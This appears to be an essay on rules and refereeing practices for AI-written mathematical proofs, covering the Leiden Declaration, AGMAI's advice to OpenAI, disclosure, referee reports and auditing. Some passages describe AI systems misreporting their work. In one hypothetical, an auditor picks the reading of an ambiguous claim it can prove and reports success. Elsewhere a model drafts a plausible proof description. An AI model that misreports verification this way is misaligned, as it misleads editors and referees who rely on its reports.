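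A proof assistant doesn't share a language model's blind spots, because its kernel applies fixed rules. Checking that a formal statement matches the original theorem is more vulnerable to them. If one model translates the theorem into Lean and another confirms the translation, both may misread it in the same way. Eigner and colleagues therefore argue that agreement between AI systems is no evidence that a translation is faithful. This slightly overstates the problem, since a second model will catch some mistakes, but the warning is justified.

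In the spring of 2026, Meta tried to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. The project produced about 45,000 declarations that Lean accepted, and relied mainly on other AI systems to check that they matched the books. It reported formalizing 56 percent of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy, one of the Lean users quoted by Bastounis and colleagues, said he could not find a single one without a fatal error. These forum comments are not a systematic audit, and they don't show how accurate the other 25 translations were. But McCarthy found the problem by comparing the formal statements with the book, which a referee can do without following the proofs.

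## The rules journals and societies are adopting

A referee who accepts a Lean proof of a theorem still needs somebody to answer for the written paper. On 2 June 2026, a working group of 16 researchers proposed in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* that responsibility for correctness and citations should lie "exclusively with the human authors", whatever tools they used (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026).

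The Declaration followed a conference in Leiden in September 2025. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at the end of August that more than 3,000 mathematicians had signed it. Its recommendations to mathematicians, societies, funders, governments and companies are not binding, and an editor can enforce them only if the journal adopts them.

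### Responsibility, disclosure and extra scrutiny

Making a person responsible for an AI-written proof restores some of the assurance a referee gets when an author vouches for their work. But people can sign a proof they haven't read, so the rule doesn't guarantee that the referee will have anyone who can explain a difficult step.

Companies have also offered to answer for their results. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in Scientific American said the company takes responsibility for the correctness of its August results. A company can keep part of such a promise by correcting errors quickly. OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 manuscripts the day after its October release, while an error in Voevodsky's lemma went uncorrected for years. But a referee who can't see how one line of a proof follows from the line before needs a mathematician's explanation, and OpenAI's promise doesn't specify who would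 give it.

The Leiden working group also asks authors to add a section to each paper disclosing the language models, proof assistants and other software they used. Referees should follow the publisher's rules on AI and say how they used it. Disclosure does not show that a proof is correct, but it can help referees decide where to spend their time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a journal receives 50 human-written papers, of which 95 percent are right, and 50 AI-written papers, of which 60 percent are right. Suppose also that a referee catches 30 percent of wrong papers in five hours, 50 percent in ten and 70 percent in 15. If every paper gets ten hours, about 11 wrong papers get through. If referees know which papers are AI-written, they can spend 15 hours on each of those and five on each of the others. The total time is the same, but about eight wrong papers get through.

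This depends on authors being honest. If half of the AI-written papers are undeclared and get only five hours of refereeing each, nearly 12 wrong papers pass review. That is slightly worse than having no disclosure, although the referees save 250 hours.

The working group also wants mathematical organisations to hold automated results to standards that address the technique's risks. According to Scientific American, AI is prone to subtle errors, which extra scrutiny can help catch. The suggested standards are human descriptions of the central arguments, formal verification where appropriate, cross-checks between theory and computation, and external review before submission.

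A human description of the central arguments would probably help a referee most. It would show where a person thinks the difficulty lies, and someone who can write one can probably answer questions about it. But requiring one could keep correct proofs out of journals. ProofCouncil's June solution to Problem 5, which all three referees called essentially flawless, had no author who could have written such a description. A model can also draft a plausible description in minutes, so an editor would still need to question the submitter about it.

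External reviewers can vouch for a proof when its submitter can't, as they did for the unit distance proof, but they come from the same small group of experts as referees. Suppose outside experts spend ten hours on each of 100 proofs, of which 60 are right, and catch half of the wrong ones. The remaining 80 go to a journal, where referees spend another ten hours on each and again catch half of the wrong ones. Ten wrong proofs get through, after 1,800 hours of expert time. With refereeing alone, 20 would get through, after 1,000 hours.

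Cross-checks can take much less work. The reviewer who recalculated the constant 0.6044 in OpenAI's August release tested one consequence of a long argument without redoing all of it.

Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026) argue in *AI and Mathematical Research* that the requirements for correctness and verifiability should be the same whatever tool the author used. Their position is compatible with calls for special AI standards if the requirement is that a referee be reasonably convinced, because convincing a referee takes more evidence when nobody understands the proof.

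Another critic, profbachman, writes in *The Leiden Declaration* that the recommendations do more to preserve the culture of mathematics than its values. This criticism seems fair for the rule that only humans may receive credit, which would end Zeilberger's practice of listing his computer as a co-author but wouldn't make any of his proofs more reliable. It is less fair for the requests for complete references and formal proofs, which make a referee's job easier.

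### Which rules can stop a paper

Preprint servers and journals can enforce their rules by refusing papers. In January 2023 arXiv announced that authors must report significant use of language models and may not list one as an author. It added that everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents. The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many journals follow, took much the same position the next month.

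These rules have more force than the Declaration, but they too deal mainly with disclosure and responsibility. Neither announcement required an author to understand every proof in the paper. An author could disclose that a model wrote a proof, sign it without reading it, and still comply with the letter of both.

Mathematical societies have begun to add their own rules. The London Mathematical Society has a policy on AI and publications, and directs readers to it in its news item *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). According to the Leiden working group, the American Mathematical Society, the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics and the International Mathematical Union's Committee on Publishing have also produced material on the subject. The group wants societies to lead on guidelines for authorship, attribution and reviewing that would supplement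 publishers' own.

Rules for referees can conflict with the machine checking described earlier. In 2023 Springer Nature, which publishes *Inventiones*, asked referees not to upload manuscripts to generative AI tools. This protects confidential work but stops referees from using a language model to look for errors. The rule makes less sense for a paper that is already on arXiv. For other papers, a journal could run the checker itself, under an agreement that keeps the manuscript private, and send the results to the referee.

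Some restrictions apply to a whole type of paper, whoever wrote it. In the forum thread that Buzzard started, Timothy Chow mentioned that arXiv's computer science section had begun rejecting review articles and position papers because language models make them easy to produce. A mathematics journal can't do the same with proofs, since nearly every paper it publishes contains them.

A new repository called Hexagon is more permissive. It accepts work if the contributor believes in good faith that it is correct and of interest, and has made a good-faith effort to cite earlier work. Someone who trusts a model because of its past successes could believe in good faith that a proof is correct without reading it. These conditions may be reasonable for a repository, but a referee shouldn't treat a proof's presence there as evidence that anybody has checked it.

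### What AGMAI recommended to OpenAI

A company can avoid journal rules by publishing on its own website or on GitHub. In September 2026 nine mathematicians, including Gowers, Hairer and Wood, formed the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) to advise such companies. According to AGMAI, OpenAI had approached some of them about an external advisory board, and they agreed with the company to create an independent group instead.

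Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, adds that members are unpaid and that nobody else takes part in their conversations. Members have signed nothing that limits their public statements, apart from the usual confidentiality requirements. But they have no power over a company's decisions.

AGMAI asked mathematicians for advice and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (29 September 2026) first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. Its other recommendations are for companies that continue such testing.

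AGMAI distinguishes results by whether anyone understands them. A mathematician who fully understands a paper should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, however the proof was produced. This gives referees most of what they normally get from an author. Talks are particularly useful because someone who doesn't understand a proof would struggle to answer an hour of questions from specialists.

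If nobody understands a result, the company should search the literature for related ideas and have a model rewrite the proof in the style of an ordinary paper. It should also publish information about how it produced the result. The table compares some of the recommendations with what OpenAI released a week later.

| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Name the model | It described an internal model without naming it |
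| Publish the prompts | It did not publish them |
| Summarize the model's reasoning for each result | It gave summaries for 10 of 372 families |
| Give the time and estimated cost for each result | It gave an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing |
| Formalize proofs as far as possible | It formalized about 42 percent of the main results |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | It used its own GitHub repository |
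| Record later changes | It posts corrections as new versions and keeps the old ones public |
| Explain how many comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how the company chose the problems | It gave statistics on the number attempted |
| Support work on human understanding | It promised to fund workshops and conferences |

Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* and IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describe what OpenAI left out. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes the ten summaries, the versioned corrections and the promised funding.

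### Did OpenAI follow the advice?

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company has "drawn on" AGMAI's advice, but does not claim that it followed all of it. OpenAI says it is still looking into repositories run by the mathematical community, and promises better citations and exposition in future releases.

AGMAI left it to the mathematical community to judge how well OpenAI had followed the recommendations. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that AGMAI stressed that its involvement did not validate the results, so Engadget's description of them as "confirmed" by the group is misleading. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují* quotes the group as calling the release a beginning, not the end, of the process of human understanding.

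The Association for Human Mathematics was much more critical. It accused OpenAI of ignoring AGMAI's central premise, that companies should not test advanced problems on internal models, and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company (AHM 2026). The accusation is only partly fair. OpenAI had announced earlier in September that its model had solved more than 100 open problems, so it could not have complied with the request for those. Publishing the proofs was also better for referees than announcing them and keeping them private.

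OpenAI had received similar advice before AGMAI existed. In August it invited about 40 mathematicians to discuss how to publish AI results. Bryna Kra, who attended and also belonged to the Leiden working group, recalls in *OpenAI met une nouvelle fois en colère la communauté des mathématiciens* that the mathematicians urged the company to publish papers explaining the results. She thinks OpenAI did not follow this advice.

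Without the model's name and prompts, a referee can't tell whether the next manuscript comes from the same system or how much help a person gave the system, which makes it harder to establish a track record. Most of the missing information wouldn't help anyone check a finished proof, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on the prompt that produced it. Engadget reports that Andrew Sutherland advises treating claims about solving problems with a single agent as unverified until people can replicate them.

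A count of the problems a model failed to solve also doesn't show how often its claimed proofs are wrong. Suppose a model tries 4,000 problems and proves 400 of them correctly. If it produces 100 wrong proofs and gives up on the other 3,500 problems, 80 percent of its claimed proofs are right. If it produces 1,200 wrong proofs and gives up on 2,400 problems, only 25 percent are right. The model solves 10 percent of the problems in both cases, but a referee would want to read its claimed proofs much more skeptically in the second. The company would therefore need to report wrong proofs separately from problems on which the model gave up.

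AGMAI took a firmer position on the result that OpenAI withheld in late October, evidently its proof about Yang–Mills theory. According to Hindustan Times, the five physicists in charge of the proof wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it. In a reply quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, AGMAI argued that there was "no scientific reason" for further delay because the Lean formalization OpenAI had said it was waiting for was now complete.

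The physicists' caution resembles the checking authors normally do before submitting a paper, and it might prevent a false announcement from spreading. But OpenAI had already announced the result, which left other specialists with a claim they couldn't check. A company that wants a private check should finish it before announcing that the problem is solved.

### Reports that state what the referee checked

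Some proposals would change the referee's report instead of the author's duties. At present, even the editor may not know which pages the referee read closely.

Sienicki and Sienicki audited the project that reviewed OpenAI's August results. The project asks its reviewers to state what they checked, what they remain unsure of, any conflicts of interest and any significant use of AI. Reviewers judge correctness separately from originality and importance, and consider whether the Lean statement matches the published theorem.

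If a referee states which parts of a proof they checked, an editor who can find a second referee can direct that person to the rest. Suppose each referee reads 40 percent of the proof closely. If they choose their passages independently, they cover 64 percent of it on average. If the second starts with what the first left out, they cover 80 percent in the same time. The gain will usually be smaller, because the editor may still want both to read the most important steps.

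Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish two problems that referees often both call gaps. An unresolved gap is a necessary step without enough justification, whereas an expository omission is a missing passage that a reader can restore without changing the claim. They count a calculation in Chapter 10 of the August collection as an expository omission because the manuscript calls an optimization "direct" without showing the steps.

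The distinction between an expository omission and an unresolved gap is especially useful for an AI-written proof that nobody understands. Another mathematician could fill in the omission, but the gap may need an idea that the submitter can't supply. An editor who knows which one the referee found can better judge whether to ask for a revision.

Reviews are labelled by how the reviewer used AI. H means a person wrote the review and disclosed no significant help from generative AI, and HA means a person wrote it and disclosed such help. AH means AI led the analysis and a person independently checked and adopted it. If the records don't show which label applies, the review is left unlabelled.

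These labels help an editor avoid counting several reports based on the same model as independent opinions. But they don't measure accuracy, and a careful AH review may be better than a hasty H one. Referees may also fear that admitting they skipped ten pages will make them look lazy, so editors would have to make clear that they prefer such an admission to a vague assurance.

### Verifying and auditing the claims

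In November 2026, Eigner and colleagues proposed a more formal procedure called "trust, but verify, audit and attribute". A person first lists the claims and says what would establish each one. Several programs then check them. Each program must be written from the original wording, not translated from another program's code, so that one misreading doesn't spread to all of them.

Next, an auditor, which can be an AI system, compares what each program checked with what the person claimed. The auditor may not replace a claim with an easier one, and may not add an assumption or repair the author's argument without disclosing it. If the auditor finds that a statement has changed, the audit stops until a person decides what to do.

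Suppose a paper claims that the largest value of xe^(−x) for positive x is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so the claim is false if 0.37 is meant exactly but true if it is rounded to two decimal places. An AI system could choose the reading it can prove and report success. Under this procedure, it must check the two readings separately, and a person then reviews which one the author meant.

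The auditor gives each claim one of five verdicts: faithful, proof changed, statement changed, undecided or not proven. "Proof changed" would fit the flawed factorization in the previous section, where Lean accepted a correct proof of the theorem that differed from the author's. An editor who saw this verdict would know that the formalization supports the theorem but not the printed argument.

Finally, a report records which decisions the person made and which the AI made. This could help an editor tell whether a mathematician has adopted a proof or merely approved the software's choices. However, the procedure doesn't require the person to write any proofs, so a submitter could settle what the theorem means and still be unable to explain why it is true. The procedure therefore mainly helps with statement matching, and the referee may still have nobody to ask about a gap.

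If the procedure is used on hundreds of manuscripts that a company has already published, somebody other than the author may have to decide what an ambiguous claim means, as the June referees did with the word "admissible". Eigner and colleagues have demonstrated their mathematical tools on a small example with two claims, which doesn't show how well the procedure would work on a research paper.

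### Can editors detect undisclosed AI use?

Many of these rules depend on submitters telling the truth about their use of AI, and the text of a proof is poor evidence of whether AI wrote it. Suppose 20 of 100 submissions are AI-written, and a detector flags 80 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest. It would flag 24 papers, eight of them human-written, so a journal that acted on the detector alone would make eight false accusations.

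Banning AI would give people even more reason to hide their use of it. Alfes and colleagues warn that blanket bans may push AI use to where nobody can see it. A journal can reduce the incentive to hide AI use by not rejecting papers merely for disclosing it. Chow's objection to Riehl's norm still applies, though, if disclosure brings more work.

Testing whether a submitter understands a proof is easier than testing whether a model wrote it. The referee could send the editor a few questions about key steps, and the editor could put them to the submitter in a short call, which would keep the referee anonymous. A well-prepared submitter might get through without understanding everything, and a nervous one might do badly despite understanding the proof, so the call would be better used to decide whether to read further than as an exam. It would take some of the editor's time, but usually much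 less than a referee would need for a careful reading.

### Where does AI use begin?

Authors can't disclose AI use consistently if they don't know what counts as use. In the thread Buzzard started, Niels Voss said he uses language models somewhat like a search engine, and compared publishing every conversation with a model to publishing one's whole search history. Chow also pointed out that mathematicians don't normally record every false start, and that doing so can make a paper harder to follow.

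Terence Tao saw more value in such records. When he worked with AlphaEvolve, an AI system that improves its solutions through repeated attempts, he found the intermediate attempts in some ways more interesting than the final results. He suggested that authors could share their prompts and conversations as well as disclose that they used AI.

These views are easier to reconcile if the paper and the records are separate. An author could put the conversations in an online supplement and add a short statement to the paper about the steps that matter. From "A model found the proof of Lemma 3, and the second author has checked it", a referee can learn who can answer questions about that lemma. A general statement such as "We used a language model" will be of very little use to referees once most authors write it.

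AGMAI's distinction between papers that a person understands and papers that nobody understands also avoids much of the difficulty. The first group includes papers by a mathematician who got one idea from a model and worked out the rest, and papers by someone who has fully understood a proof that a model wrote. Jointly written papers are still hard to classify because the authors may understand some parts and not others, so a journal would have to ask about each major step.

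### Would the rules shut outsiders out?

Several proposed safeguards are easier for well-connected authors to meet. A professor can ask a colleague for external review and explain a proof at seminars, while an amateur or a mathematician at a small university may know nobody suitable. Formalization may also favour authors who can afford the strongest models. When an author discloses AI use, a referee may be quicker to dismiss the paper if the author is unknown than if the author is famous.

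The Leiden working group wants mathematicians to welcome new contributors and explain their standards clearly. Journals could do this by letting an author without contacts either submit a formal proof, which Lean checks in the same way whoever wrote it, or answer the editor's questions about the key steps. Asking all authors the same questions would also give unknown ones a chance to show that they understand their work, which referees now often assume only of people with a reputation.
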